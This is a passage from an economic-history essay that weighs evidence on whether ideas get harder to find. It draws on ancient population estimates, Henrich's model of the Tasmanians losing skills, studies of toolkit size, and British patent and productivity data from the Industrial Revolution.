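The calculations so far treat the population figures as more reliable than they are. For the foraging era, Kremer used three estimates published in 1960 by the ecologist Edward Deevey, who later conceded that his treatment "was not very professional". According to Birchenall (2007), in *Population and Technology*, Deevey assumed that humans had occupied an ever larger area over the past million years, at ever higher densities. These assumptions build accelerating growth into the estimates, because population is area multiplied by density. The density assumption is also doubtful, because foragers who moved into temperate regions seem to have lived at lower densities than those in the tropics.

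Newer estimates may be no better. The economist Robin Hanson replaced Deevey's figures with others, including one of half a million people some 750,000 years ago. Roodman checked the source of that number and found that the area and population density stated there multiply to 9.65 million. The researcher who made the estimate agreed that there was probably a mistake. If the larger figure were right, the human population would have more than halved by 10,000 BCE. With errors this large, nobody can estimate β for foragers from world population growth.

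The farming era has more evidence, though much of it comes from a single book, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), which Kremer and Roodman both used. Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what he believes is one speculative paragraph. For later centuries McEvedy and Jones could draw on Roman and Chinese censuses, but Guinnane argues in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* that the populations given for most countries before 1500 are still little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones often guessed a population from how well they thought the local economy was doing, so an economist who infers technology from such a figure may only be recovering their view of the economy.

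Other published series agree with theirs to within about 30%, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because, as Roodman notes, their compilers copied and adjusted each other's numbers. The error is 75% in either direction for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE, according to a historical database that Roodman used to set his weights.

Errors of that size can erase the acceleration. By Kremer's count, population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 and by 0.073% a year from then until 1600, so the growth rate seems to have doubled. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who commented on Garfinkel's essay, pointed out that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of the year 1 would change this comparison. If 255 million people were alive then instead of 170 million, the two rates become 0.042% and 0.047%, which are practically the same.

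The estimate of b also depends on the starting date. A crude way to estimate b is to compare one early interval in Kremer's table with the half-century after 1700. Starting from 10,000 BCE gives a b of about 0.86, but starting from 5000 BCE gives 0.48, and 4000 BCE gives 0.35. The 0.86 estimate depends on one very slow interval, in which population supposedly rose from 4 million to 5 million over five thousand years. If population was 2 million at the start of that interval, it grew four times as fast.

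Kremer reasonably argued that random errors in population estimates tend to hide the pattern he was looking for, in which larger populations grow faster. If an estimate is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, so a low population appears to go with high growth. He also thought that McEvedy and Jones had no theory of accelerating growth in mind and expected population to level off after each big change in technology. Neither argument helps with Deevey's figures, where the pattern comes from the assumptions used to produce them.

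Roodman checked his result by scaling the old figures up or down together, with larger changes for the most ancient dates. His estimate of b stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. This tests whether the result holds if the early figures are all too high or all too low, but it doesn't test for an error in one particular century, like the one Christiano described.

Birchenall tested how much the result depends on recent data. He could not reject accelerating growth using data up to 200 BCE, but he found no sign of it using data up to 1500, because growth slowed after 200 BCE. A forecast from the data up to 1500 would have put world population in 2000 at less than a billion. He concluded that the apparent trend comes from recent changes in growth. The slowdown could also reflect the fall of empires and other bad luck, but a trend that depends on the last five centuries of data is a weak basis for estimating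 β in the farming era.

Archaeologists can estimate population growth without relying on McEvedy and Jones by counting radiocarbon-dated remains from different periods, assuming that more people leave more remains. In several of these series, Garfinkel found bursts of rapid growth in particular regions, which the researchers who compiled the data usually link to the start of intensive farming there. Christiano distrusted the method for those periods because people who change how they live also change what they leave in the ground. He also suspected that researchers had dated the start of "intensive farming" by looking at when growth sped up. Garfinkel conceded that this was possible, and put the chance that the radiocarbon data are nearly useless for this question at about one in three.

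β would be hard to estimate even from a perfect radiocarbon series. When people adopt farming, the land can suddenly support many more of them, and the population grows fast until it catches up. Such a burst shows that technology had jumped, perhaps because farmers arrived from somewhere else, but we can learn little from it about how hard the next idea was to find.

### One accelerating process or separate growth modes

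Kremer and Roodman fit a single equation to thousands of years of data. Hanson (1998) proposed in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* that the economy instead passed through a few distinct modes, each with its own constant growth rate. In his preferred version of the model, revised in 2000, world output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming. In the industrial mode it doubles about every six years, a rate the world economy was still approaching. This version's average error was 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best single accelerating curve.

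In Hanson's account, growth within a mode is exponential at a constant rate, which means that b is zero. If λ is 1 and α is 0.3, β must then be 3.3, surprisingly close to the modern estimate. On this reading, ideas could have been getting harder to find at about the same rate for farmers as for modern laboratories, and the jumps between modes would come from changes in θ. But growth sped up about 250-fold between hunting and farming, and it is hard to believe that farmers were 250 times better than foragers at turning effort into ideas. Some of the gap may be an error, since the hunting rate depends on the mistaken population figure that Roodman found. Another possible explanation for constant growth within a mode is that both λ and β were zero and technology improved at a steady rate no matter how many people there were.

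In their exchange, Christiano defended the model of a single accelerating process. A model with three growth rates has more adjustable numbers, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. He thought people took the three-rate model seriously mainly because they had grown up hearing about an agricultural and an industrial revolution. That model also fits badly after 1500, the period with the best data, because growth rose gradually over several centuries. He accepted that the figures between the years 1 and 1500 were too noisy to show acceleration. But he noted that these figures had been one of the main pieces of evidence against a smooth acceleration, because growth in those centuries was slower than the smooth curve predicts.

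Christiano's best argument relies on very little data. If population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, and had grown at that same rate for the previous ten thousand years, it would have multiplied about 13,000-fold before the year 0. Kremer's series implies a 42-fold increase, and the difference is too large for any plausible error to explain. So growth must have been slower on average in the early part of the farming era, unless population grew much less after the year 0 than people think. Christiano also considered that possibility. If population only doubled between the year 0 and 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold increase over the earlier ten thousand years, which is well within the possible error of the 42-fold estimate.

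Garfinkel replied that a transition between two modes would also produce a few centuries of rising growth, especially if it spread slowly from country to country. He added that potatoes and maize from the Americas had raised population in the Old World after 1500, which was something of a one-off. His main reason for doubting a single process was that the sources of growth seemed so different. Foragers could not accumulate much capital because they kept moving, and human evolution may have driven much of their growth. Farmers cleared land, bred better crops and acquired draft animals. He found it hard to believe that one equation with fixed parameters could describe both, though he did not think the case for separate modes was much stronger than the case for noisy acceleration.

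Roodman's β of 1.5 and Hanson's implied 3.3 could both be correct descriptions of the same past. Hanson suggested that a faster mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size. If so, b could be zero within each mode and still positive over the whole of history, because larger populations would reach the next mode sooner. Fitting one curve to all of history would then give a lower β than studying a single mode.

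Roodman's results give some support to this. The errors in his equation come in runs. Growth was repeatedly faster than expected in the nineteenth century and has been slower than expected since 1960. If the equation were complete, its errors should be independent of each other, so a century of unusually fast growth would not help predict growth in the next. A slowly changing θ would produce long runs like these. When Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700, actual world output in 1820 was higher than in about nine out of ten of the simulated histories. He has since said that growth may well accelerate in episodes, and that he knows of no simple equation that would produce them.

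## Evidence from small and isolated societies

World population figures are too poor to show how hard it was for foragers to find new ideas. Another approach is to compare societies of different sizes at a single date. These comparisons suggest that small societies progressed slowly partly because they lost knowledge they once had, and the standard idea production function has no term for such losses.

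### Lands cut off by rising seas

When the last ice age ended, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several inhabited parts of the world. From about 10,000 BCE until Columbus, the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania, and tiny Flinders Island near Tasmania had almost no contact with one another. Kremer treats this isolation as a natural experiment. If all five started with similar technology and equally dense populations, the larger lands had more potential inventors and should have progressed faster.

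By 1500, the five lands ranked in the same order by technology as by size. The Old World ranked first, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians were foragers, but they had boomerangs, spear-throwers and polished stone tools, all of which the Tasmanians lacked. The people of Flinders Island had died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If size had no effect on technology, the chance that the two rankings would match is 1 in 120, or 1 in 24 without Flinders Island.

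Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but population may not explain the pattern either. Larger lands also tend to have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. The Flinders islanders may have died out without forgetting anything. *Life on the edge*, a 2026 study of early foragers on Malta, notes that small, remote islands have little land and food, and that small groups can die out just from fluctuations in their numbers.

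Kremer also used the five lands to test his model's predictions about population density. He set the scale exponent, b, to 1, gave every land the same starting density of 0.031 people per square kilometre, and chose the research productivity that made the Old World reach its actual density. The last column of the table shows the results of the same calculation with b set to 0.4.

| Land | Area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | Predicted if b = 1 | Predicted if b = 0.4 |
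|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 | 0.38 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 | 0.085 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 | 0.035 |

If b is 1, the prediction is about right for Australia but six times too low for the Americas. If b is 0.4, it is right for the Americas but three times too high for Australia, though more than half of Australia is desert. With a λ of 1 and a fixed-factor share of 0.3, these values of b correspond to β values of 0 and 2. Kremer's population figure for the Americas is also at the low end of published estimates. If the true figure was four times as high, b would have to be about 0.2, which would make β about 2.7. The five cases suggest that larger populations progress faster, but they provide almost no information about the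 exponent.

### How a small population can lose skills

Neither value of b can explain why the Tasmanians seem to have lost tools that their ancestors made. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a mechanism for such losses. His *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) reports that Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tools when Europeans arrived, while Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At a site called Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago. By 4,000 years ago there was one for every fifteen, and by about 3,500 years ago there were none.

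In Henrich's model, each learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies are worse than the original by some typical amount, a, which is larger for skills that are hard to learn. But copies also vary, with a spread of s, so a few learners surpass the person they copied, through luck or experiment. The next generation then copies the best of these. A larger group has more chances to produce an unusually good copy, so its best practitioner is usually better. With N learners, the result is:

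change in average skill per generation = −a + s × (0.577 + ln N)

The 0.577 is a constant that comes from the statistical distribution Henrich assumed for copying errors. Skill improves only if N exceeds a threshold:

N* = e^(a/s − 0.577)

The threshold is about 620 learners if a is 7 times s, about 1,670 if it is 8 times, and about 4,550 if it is 9 times. Henrich estimated that about 800 of Tasmania's 4,000 people were potential learners of any one skill, after leaving out children, older people and the sex that did not practise it. If the flooding of the land bridge had cut the pool of learners from 4,000 to 800, a skill with a ratio of 7 would have kept improving, though more slowly, while one with a ratio of 8 would have begun to decay. This could explain why Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer while bone tools disappeared.

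In Henrich's model, people can reinvent a useful skill after losing it, but the skill decays again as others copy it badly. Some skills may also have too many steps for one person to work out. *Use it or lose it*, a 2025 model of how Neanderthals might have obtained fire, assumes this even for lighting a campfire from a wildfire, which requires finding a suitable ember, carrying it home, having dry wood ready, and arranging the wood so that air can get in.

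Henrich compared Tasmania with other places to rule out climate as the explanation. The foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived in a similar but colder climate and also hunted seals and birds. They had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn bark canoes. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people, lived on two tropical islands and had little contact with mainland Australia. They tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting tools among 23 forager groups.

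Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject this account of Tasmania. They argue that bone points are the only tools the Tasmanians are known to have abandoned, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and grinding the end. The Tasmanians kept making woven baskets and bark canoes, which are harder to make. If they are right, this conflicts with Henrich's model, which predicts that harder skills are lost before easier ones. Henrich had suggested that people used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing, so the lost skill may have been harder than making the points. But this is an inference from wear on similar tools elsewhere, and the Tasmanian case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests.

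Vaesen and colleagues also object that children in small societies mostly learn from their parents, not from the best practitioner. They found no link between population and skill in simulations where everyone copied a parent. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a reply by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, answers this objection convincingly. In the 2004 model, skills change more slowly when learners copy the best person only some of the time, but the threshold stays the same. Fieldwork also suggests that people learn from their parents first and later from anyone noticeably better. Among the Aka of central Africa, for example, boys say they learned most skills from their fathers, but they learn elephant hunting from great hunters.

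### Adding loss to the equation

The simplest way to include forgetting in the idea production function is to subtract a constant:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β) − δ

The loss rate, δ (delta), is the percentage of technology that people forget or fail to pass on each year. Kremer mentioned this rate in a footnote but thought it mattered only in special cases such as Flinders Island. Kuruc (2024), in *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History*, includes loss in a growth model and calls it "essentially unstudied".

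Losing knowledge can keep technology from advancing even if ideas never get harder to find. Suppose β is 0, λ is 1, and 1,000 people discover enough to raise technology by 0.02% a year. If they also lose 0.02% a year, they make no progress. At the same loss rate, technology would grow by 0.02% a year in a group of 2,000 and shrink by 0.01% a year in a group of 500. An observer might wrongly conclude that the group of 1,000 had run out of easy ideas.

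If β is positive and effort is fixed, technology rises only until discovery equals loss, instead of rising forever.

An economist who leaves out δ can estimate a β that is too low or too high. In the example with a β of 0, doubling the population from 2,000 to 4,000 triples growth, from 0.02% to 0.06% a year. The economist would infer a b of 1.58 and, using the Malthusian formula with a fixed-factor share of 0.3, calculate a β of about −2. In a second example, effort is constant, the true β is 0.5, and each year discoveries initially add 0.03% to technology while losses subtract 0.02%. By the time technology has risen 44%, discovery has slowed to 0.025% a year and net growth has halved from 0.01% to 0.005%, so the economist would estimate a β of 1.9.

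Henrich's model resembles the first of these cases. The change in people's skill does not depend on their current skill, so if we treat skill as the logarithm of technology, β is 0. Small groups still lose skill. However, copying loss is larger for harder skills, so δ may rise as technology advances. This would slow progress much as a positive β does, but because ideas had become harder to retain rather than to find.

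Larger societies can also lose knowledge if only a few people have it. Henrich and colleagues cite potters in the Levant in the fifth and third millennia BCE, who used a wheel to shape coiled clay, which was more efficient than shaping it by hand. The few specialists who knew the technique worked only for the elite, and it disappeared each time the elite's fortunes collapsed, until many more potters learned it.

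### Whether larger groups have more tools

If small groups forget more or invent less, they should have fewer and simpler tools. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested this in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010) by comparing the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten island societies around the time of early European contact. Islands with larger populations had more kinds of tools, and their tools had more parts on average.

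In 2005, the archaeologist Mark Collard and his colleagues found that temperature and plant growth predicted the number and complexity of tools among 20 forager groups from several continents, while population did not. They thought people made more elaborate tools where the food supply was riskier.

Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found an effect of population among farmers and herders in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, which counted the food-getting tools of 40 small-scale societies. Population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in the total number of tool parts, with all three measured in logarithms. A group one standard deviation above average in population was about half a standard deviation above average in number of tools. Controlling for rainfall and temperature hardly changed these results.

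Collard and colleagues suggest three reasons why farmers and foragers might differ. Risk may matter more to people who depend on wild food. Foragers may share information more freely, which would make up for their small populations. Or population may matter only above some size. The largest forager group in the earlier sample had about 12,000 people, and many of the farming groups were much larger.

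Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population alongside at least one rival explanation, and only the two on food producers found an effect of population. Neither of these two controlled for specialisation. A larger society can support full-time blacksmiths and carpenters, who may make more complex things because they practise more, even if copying errors play no part.

Henrich and colleagues reply that three of the six negative studies used much the same data and that another contained no test, which would leave three independent results. They also say that Collard's forager studies measured the wrong population. The model depends on how many people share knowledge, but the studies used the sizes of individual groups, which traded and intermarried with their neighbours. One study counted nine Shoshone groups as separate populations.

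The head counts are doubtful. Henrich and colleagues compared 15 of the counts with an independent review of the same groups and found that only one matched. For the North Foothills Yokuts of California, one source gives 360 people and the other 3,900. Errors like these would tend to hide a real effect of population size.

Collard and colleagues argued that contact between groups could not explain the difference, because they used similar head counts for farmers and still found an effect. But the farming sample included whole peoples such as the Koreans and Vietnamese, and several islands, so its head counts were probably closer to the number of people who shared knowledge.

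The negative results for foragers may therefore be weak evidence on whether population matters, though they are not evidence that it does. *Tool use as adaptation* reports a further study by Collard's group in which risk again predicted the toolkits of North American foragers. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) argues that all the forager data favour risk over Henrich's model, and that the model works only with implausibly high skill levels. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* disputes even the Oceanian result.

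Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of deciding who belongs to a group. Henrich and colleagues cite several in which larger groups became better at tasks such as tying knots, and smaller groups were more likely to lose a complex technique. A 2019 experiment with paper planes, *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, had the opposite result. Planes flew further over successive generations when each participant saw one earlier plane, but not when they saw two or four. The extra examples may have overloaded people's memory. Most of the experiments support Henrich, but results from short laboratory tasks may not apply to societies living on islands for several thousand years.

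### Why toolkits do not reveal the difficulty exponent

Even a perfect correlation between population and tools would not show how fast ideas get harder to find. In a Malthusian economy, better tools feed more people, so groups with better tools would be larger even if population had no effect on invention. Kremer's comparison is less exposed to this problem because the sea, not the inhabitants, determined how much land each group had.

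Population can affect both how much technology a society invents and how much it loses. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009), in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, argue that small, isolated societies invent less and lose more. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity*, a 2023 simulation study, makes the same distinction. A large toolkit could result from more invention or less loss.

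Suppose that technology in every society has risen until discovery equals loss. If the loss rate δ is the same everywhere, a society with 1% more people will have r = λ ÷ β percent more technology. With λ at 1 and β at 3, that is 0.33%. But if 1% more people also reduces the loss rate by 0.5%, the difference in technology becomes 1.5 ÷ 3, or 0.5%. An economist who ignored the lower loss rate would conclude that β was 2. The units are also a problem, since nobody knows how much more food a group gets when it has twice as many kinds of tools.

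These studies can measure how much knowledge a population of a given size retains. Accounting for lost knowledge could still change how we interpret the slow progress of foragers. Farmers need not have been 250 times better than foragers at turning effort into ideas, as Hanson's estimates seemed to require. If the fixed-factor share is 0.3, his growth rate for the farming era implies that technology grew by about 0.023% a year. Foragers could have discovered ideas at that same rate and made almost no progress if they also lost about 2% of their technology each century.

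The close match between discovery and loss may not be a coincidence. If r was below land's share of production, as it may have been for foragers, technology would have settled at the level where the two balanced. Nobody has measured the loss rate, so this is only a possibility. In a modern economy where TFP grows by 1% a year, a loss of 0.023% would hardly affect an estimate of β.

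## What changed in the Industrial Revolution

Technology advanced faster in industrial Britain than in earlier farming societies, so some term in the idea production function must have changed. More people may have spent more of their time inventing, which would raise research effort (R). Inventors may have become better at inventing, which would raise the efficiency multiplier (θ). Or each advance may have made the next one harder by a smaller amount than before, which would lower the difficulty exponent (β).

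A sudden rise in R or θ speeds up growth at once, while a fall in β matters only as technology advances. Suppose technology is growing by 0.5% a year and R and θ then stay fixed. Once technology has doubled, growth will have slowed to 0.06% a year if β is 3.1, but only to 0.35% if β is 0.5. A sudden start to growth is therefore evidence of more effort or better methods. Growth that doesn't fade could come from a lower β, or from effort that keeps rising.

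In Britain, growth started and then continued. *The Rise of the Engineer* (Hanlon, 2022) quotes the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who thought the true miracle was that the Industrial Revolution did not fade as earlier waves of invention had.

### More people inventing

Charles Jones attributes most of the change to effort in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001). In his model, land is fixed, better technology supports more people, and people divide their time between producing goods and looking for ideas. Inventors receive a share of total output, and more people invent when that share is larger. The share represents institutions such as patents, which let inventors profit from ideas that others could otherwise copy for free. In the model, these institutions raise R, the amount of inventing people do, without changing θ, how good they are at it.

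In Jones's simulation of the world economy from 25,000 BCE to the twentieth century, the number of new ideas per year rose about 110,000-fold. He split this increase into three factors that multiply together. The factors are consistent with a λ of about 0.75 and a φ of 0.5, so β is also 0.5. The last column of the table shows the changes that would produce these factors at those values.

| Source of the increase | Factor | Underlying change |
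|---|---|---|
| Larger population | 108 | Population up about 510-fold |
| Earlier knowledge | 4 | Technology up 16-fold |
| Larger share of output for inventors | 245 | Share up about 1,500-fold |

Earlier knowledge helps in this table because Jones counts absolute additions to technology. It hinders percentage growth, since a 16-fold rise in technology makes each percentage point four times as hard to achieve when β is 0.5. Population and the inventors' share would together have raised the growth rate about 26,000-fold, but rising difficulty reduced the increase to about 6,600-fold.

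In the simulation, the Industrial Revolution would have come more than 300 years later if the inventors' share had not risen. It would still have come because the returns to research, r, are 1.5 with these values, far above land's share of production. A growing population would eventually have produced enough inventors even if institutions had never improved.

However, this is not evidence that β stayed constant. Jones assumed, rather than estimated, that λ and φ had the same values in the Stone Age as in the twentieth century. Nobody recorded what Stone Age inventors earned, so economists have to infer their share from a model. If θ rose because of writing and schools, or if β fell, the faster growth will appear to come from a larger share for inventors in a model that allows neither change.

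The modern estimate of β, 3.1, would be hard to fit into this account. With that value, a 16-fold rise in technology would make percentage growth about 5,400 times as hard, and research effort would have had to rise about 12 billion-fold to produce the same acceleration. Even if everyone alive today were a full-time researcher, that rise would mean that the whole population of 25,000 BCE did less research than one person does now. If β has always been 3.1, θ must also have risen a lot.

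### Invention as an occupation

Hanlon's evidence on engineers suggests one way that θ could have risen. He collected the 11,243 patents filed in Britain between 1700 and 1849, excluding those communicated from abroad. He recorded each inventor's stated occupation and hand-matched patents belonging to the same person, which left 8,328 inventors. Engineers accounted for almost no patents before 1760, about 10% in the first decade of the nineteenth century, 20% in the 1840s and nearly 30% in the 1860s.

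Engineers designed things for a living, while most other inventors were manufacturers who improved things in their own trade or gentlemen for whom invention was often a hobby. Hanlon compared the verbs used in a dictionary of national biography to describe engineers, manufacturers and scientists. "Design" was the verb most closely associated with engineers, while "sell" was more associated with manufacturers and "publish" with scientists.

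Joseph Bramah's career shows how the new occupation developed. He called himself a cabinet maker when he filed his first patent in 1778, later an engine maker, and from 1795 an engineer. He went on to patent a hydraulic press, a beer engine, a planing machine, a machine for numbering banknotes and a fountain pen.

Hanlon found that engineers filed 2.07 patents each, compared with 1.52 for the average inventor, and worked on a wider range of technologies. Their patents also seem to have been more valuable. In the 1850s and 1860s, keeping a patent in force after three years cost £50, while an average worker earned about £33 a year. Owners renewed only 18% of patents, but those with an engineer among the inventors were 4.6 percentage points more likely to be renewed.

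Hanlon followed individual inventors over time to check whether talented inventors had simply chosen to become engineers. He found that inventors filed about 0.27 more patents a year once they called themselves engineers, compared with an average of 0.32 a year. Part of this increase is an artefact, because people can enter the data as engineers only by filing a patent in that year. When Hanlon dropped the first year, the increase was 0.07. He thinks the true effect lies between the two figures, a rise of between 20% and 80%.

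This increase could come from R as well as θ. A cabinet maker who becomes an engineer can spend more of the week inventing, so he may file more patents without having more ideas per hour. The direct effect on the number of patents was small. If engineers had filed only as many patents each as other inventors did, the total for 1700–1849 would have been about 4% lower. Engineers could have raised θ a great deal only if their inventions were much more useful than other people's, or if they made other inventors more productive.

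Large construction projects provide clearer evidence of better methods. In Hanlon's list of 338 major British projects, such as bridges, docks and drainage schemes, about 75% of those from 1600 to 1760 had a chief engineer who had never run one before. Parliament gave Westminster Bridge, the most expensive project of the early eighteenth century, to Charles Labelye, who had never worked on a major project, even as an assistant. After 1760 the proportion of newcomers fell to about 35%, and more than half of these newcomers had trained under an experienced engineer. Engineers now passed on to the next generation knowledge that would once have been lost after each project. John Smeaton, for example, ran 18 major projects and trained five engineers who later ran their own.

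France is a useful comparison because French inventors could draw on much of the same science and many of the same machines. Hanlon examined 11,804 French patents from 1791 to 1843 and found that engineers also filed more patents than other inventors, over a wider range of technologies. But their share of patents did not rise sharply, and manufacturers continued to dominate patenting. If the difficulty of finding ideas depends only on the ideas, it should have been similar in both countries. Institutions and training, which affect R and θ, more easily explain why the countries differed. Hanlon suggests that the French state trained engineers mainly to design public works, often for the military, while British engineers were freer to pursue inventions that would sell.

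Hanlon also built a growth model in which people at first discover ideas by accident while producing goods. Knowledge accumulates slowly until full-time invention becomes worthwhile, if people can acquire the skills cheaply enough and the law lets them profit from their inventions. The growth rate then rises and stays higher because Hanlon builds on Romer's version of the idea production function, in which β is zero. With a positive β, the increase would fade.

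### Understanding why inventions work

Mokyr's work offers a reason why the effect might not have faded. In *Long-Term Economic Growth and the History of Technology* (2005), he attributes modern growth to changes in useful knowledge that he thinks owed much to the eighteenth-century Enlightenment. He distinguishes prescriptive knowledge, which is knowing how to make something work, from propositional knowledge, which includes knowing why it works.

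People can invent a great deal without knowing why their inventions work. Econlib gives the example of James Hargreaves, who developed the spinning jenny through small mechanical improvements, without relying on any broader scientific principle. But such an inventor has little to go on except trial and error. Once he has tried the obvious variations, he can't easily tell which of the others are promising. Progress on the machine slows, and he has learned little that would help him improve anything else.

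A scientific explanation rules out some dead ends and suggests new things to try. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* (2025), written when Mokyr shared that year's prize, cites the steam engine as a technology that people improved using the science of the time. It also describes a feedback between scientific and practical knowledge that grew stronger once scientists insisted on precise measurement, controlled experiments and reproducible results.

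We can write this argument as a claim about β. Let S be the stock of explanatory knowledge, and suppose that finding new techniques gets harder only when technology runs ahead of it:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × (A ÷ S)^(−β)

If S never changes, this is the usual equation with an exponent of β. But suppose that practical advances also help science, by supplying better instruments and new puzzles, so that S rises by κ% (kappa) whenever A rises by 1%. The exponent that an economist would measure is then:

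β × (1 − κ)

If β is 3.1 and κ is 0.5, the measured exponent is 1.55. Each doubling of technology then requires 2.9 times the research effort instead of 8.6 times. If κ is 1, science keeps up completely and returns stop diminishing.

On this reading, Mokyr claims that κ was close to zero for most of history and then rose. Mokyr (2017) describes growth before the modern era as slow and intermittent, which is consistent with inventors repeatedly running out of things to try.

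A weaker version of the claim involves only θ. If the Scientific Revolution raised S once, but inventions did not feed back into science, growth would jump and then slow along the old path. The exponent falls only if scientific explanation keeps up with practical invention. An economist who sees only growth and effort cannot distinguish this feedback, or any other steady drift in θ, from a change in the ideas themselves.

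Comparing technologies within the same country could help distinguish the two versions. Better patent law or a larger supply of engineers should help with most kinds of invention. If Mokyr is right about β, returns should have diminished more slowly in technologies that science could explain than in crafts that it could not. A second test would be whether an acceleration faded when effort grew no faster than before. The available measures of British productivity cover the whole economy, so they can help only with the second test.

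### English productivity since 1250

In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) estimated English TFP from 1250 to 1870, mainly from wages and population, which are among the better measured series for such a long period. When land is fixed, a larger population lowers wages. Plagues halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose substantially. Wages fell as the population recovered, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. If productivity had grown in the meantime, wages should have been higher in 1630 than in 1300.

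After that, wages were higher than the old relationship predicted. Bouscasse and colleagues used the Black Death to measure how strongly wages respond to population, and attributed the remaining changes mainly to productivity. The table gives their estimates of growth per decade, first with land becoming less important after 1760, then with its importance held constant.

| Period | Growth if land's importance fell | 95% range | Growth if it stayed constant |
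|---|---|---|---|
| 1250–1600 | 0% | −1% to 1% | 0% |
| 1600–1810 | 2% | 1% to 4% | 3% |
| 1810–1860 | 5% | 3% to 8% | 16% |

Growth started too early to be easily explained by a single reform. It probably began before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which many economists credit with making property secure, and Bouscasse and colleagues found no large acceleration just after it. Growth also began long before engineers appeared in the patent records, so professional engineers could have helped to speed it up later but can't have started it. The spread of printing and literacy after 1450 fits the date better, and so might a growing culture of science, although Bouscasse and colleagues point out that it is hard to say exactly when such theories predict growth should begin.

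The dates are less precise than they look. In the simplest model, the probability that growth began before 1680 is 73%. The estimates allow only one break between 1550 and 1800, with a second fixed in advance at 1810, so they cannot show whether growth also changed in the 1760s, when engineers began to file patents. The measure of TFP also includes gains from trade, colonial exploitation and better institutions.

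The two centuries after 1600 still allow a rough estimate of β. England's population roughly doubled while productivity rose by about 49%, apparently at a steady rate. If research effort rose with population, λ was 1, and θ was constant, then β was about 1.8. Uncertainty about productivity growth alone gives a range for β of 0.9 to 3.7, which includes the modern estimate.

A constant β of 1.8 could also explain the acceleration that followed. Between 1780 and 1840, productivity rose by about 23%, and its growth rate went from 2% to 5% a decade. With that β, effort multiplied by θ had to rise about 3.7-fold. Population doubled, so effort per person multiplied by θ had to rise about 1.8-fold. In Hanlon's data, the number of patenting inventors rose 6.5-fold between 1770–1789 and 1830–1849, or about threefold relative to population. More inventors per person, or somewhat better ones, could easily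 account for the 1.8-fold rise.

Solving for β directly can also give very different values from the same sixty years. The table assumes that λ is 1 and θ is constant.

| Measure of research effort | Rise, 1780–1840 | β if land's importance fell | β if it stayed constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population of England | 2.1-fold | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| Inventors who filed patents | 6.5-fold | 4.5 | 0.3 |

Population probably understates the growth of effort, since a larger share of people were inventing by 1840. Patents may overstate it, because people who had always invented may have become more likely to file. The estimate also depends on how much effort is duplicated, and falls from 4.5 to 0.1 with a λ of 0.5. The English data could therefore support almost any account of what happened to β.

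### Coal and the role of land

Much of this disagreement comes from the treatment of land. Before steam power, most energy came from food, animal feed and firewood, which took a lot of land to produce. Coal provided 84 petajoules of energy in England and Wales in 1700 and 1,689 in 1850, while energy from all other sources less than doubled. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that the fixed-factor share, α, fell from 0.54 to 0.29 between 1760 and 1860. With a lower α, population growth reduces wages less, so less productivity growth is needed to explain why wages rose.

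But the steam engine was an invention, so economists who treat the switch to coal as a structural change and leave it out of productivity omit part of what inventors achieved. Including it brings productivity growth after 1810 to 16% a decade and makes inventors look far more successful. Bouscasse and colleagues say that the choice depends on how detailed a model one wants. For measuring the returns to idea production, the lower figure probably misses something important, but the higher one assumes that land mattered as much in 1860 as in 1760, which Bouscasse and colleagues call highly unrealistic.

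Economists can explain the transition without any change in the rate of invention. *Understanding growth in Europe, 1700-1870* (2009) describes a model by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott with two ways of producing goods, one of which needs land. Technology improves at a constant rate in each, for reasons outside the model. At first people use only the method that needs land, and population growth uses up the gains. Once the other method becomes worth using, population no longer holds incomes down, and living standards start to rise without any role for R, θ or β. This cannot fully explain the transition in England, where productivity growth rose even after Bouscasse and colleagues allowed for land, but it could account for much of the rise in incomes.

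The English estimate of α is higher than the 0.3 often used for farming economies. If α was also 0.54 for earlier farmers, Roodman's scale exponent of 0.55 implies a β of about 0.8, instead of the 1.5 implied by an α of 0.3. Bouscasse and colleagues caution that their figure measures how wages respond to population, and that the share of income going to landowners could have been lower.

### Whether the acceleration faded

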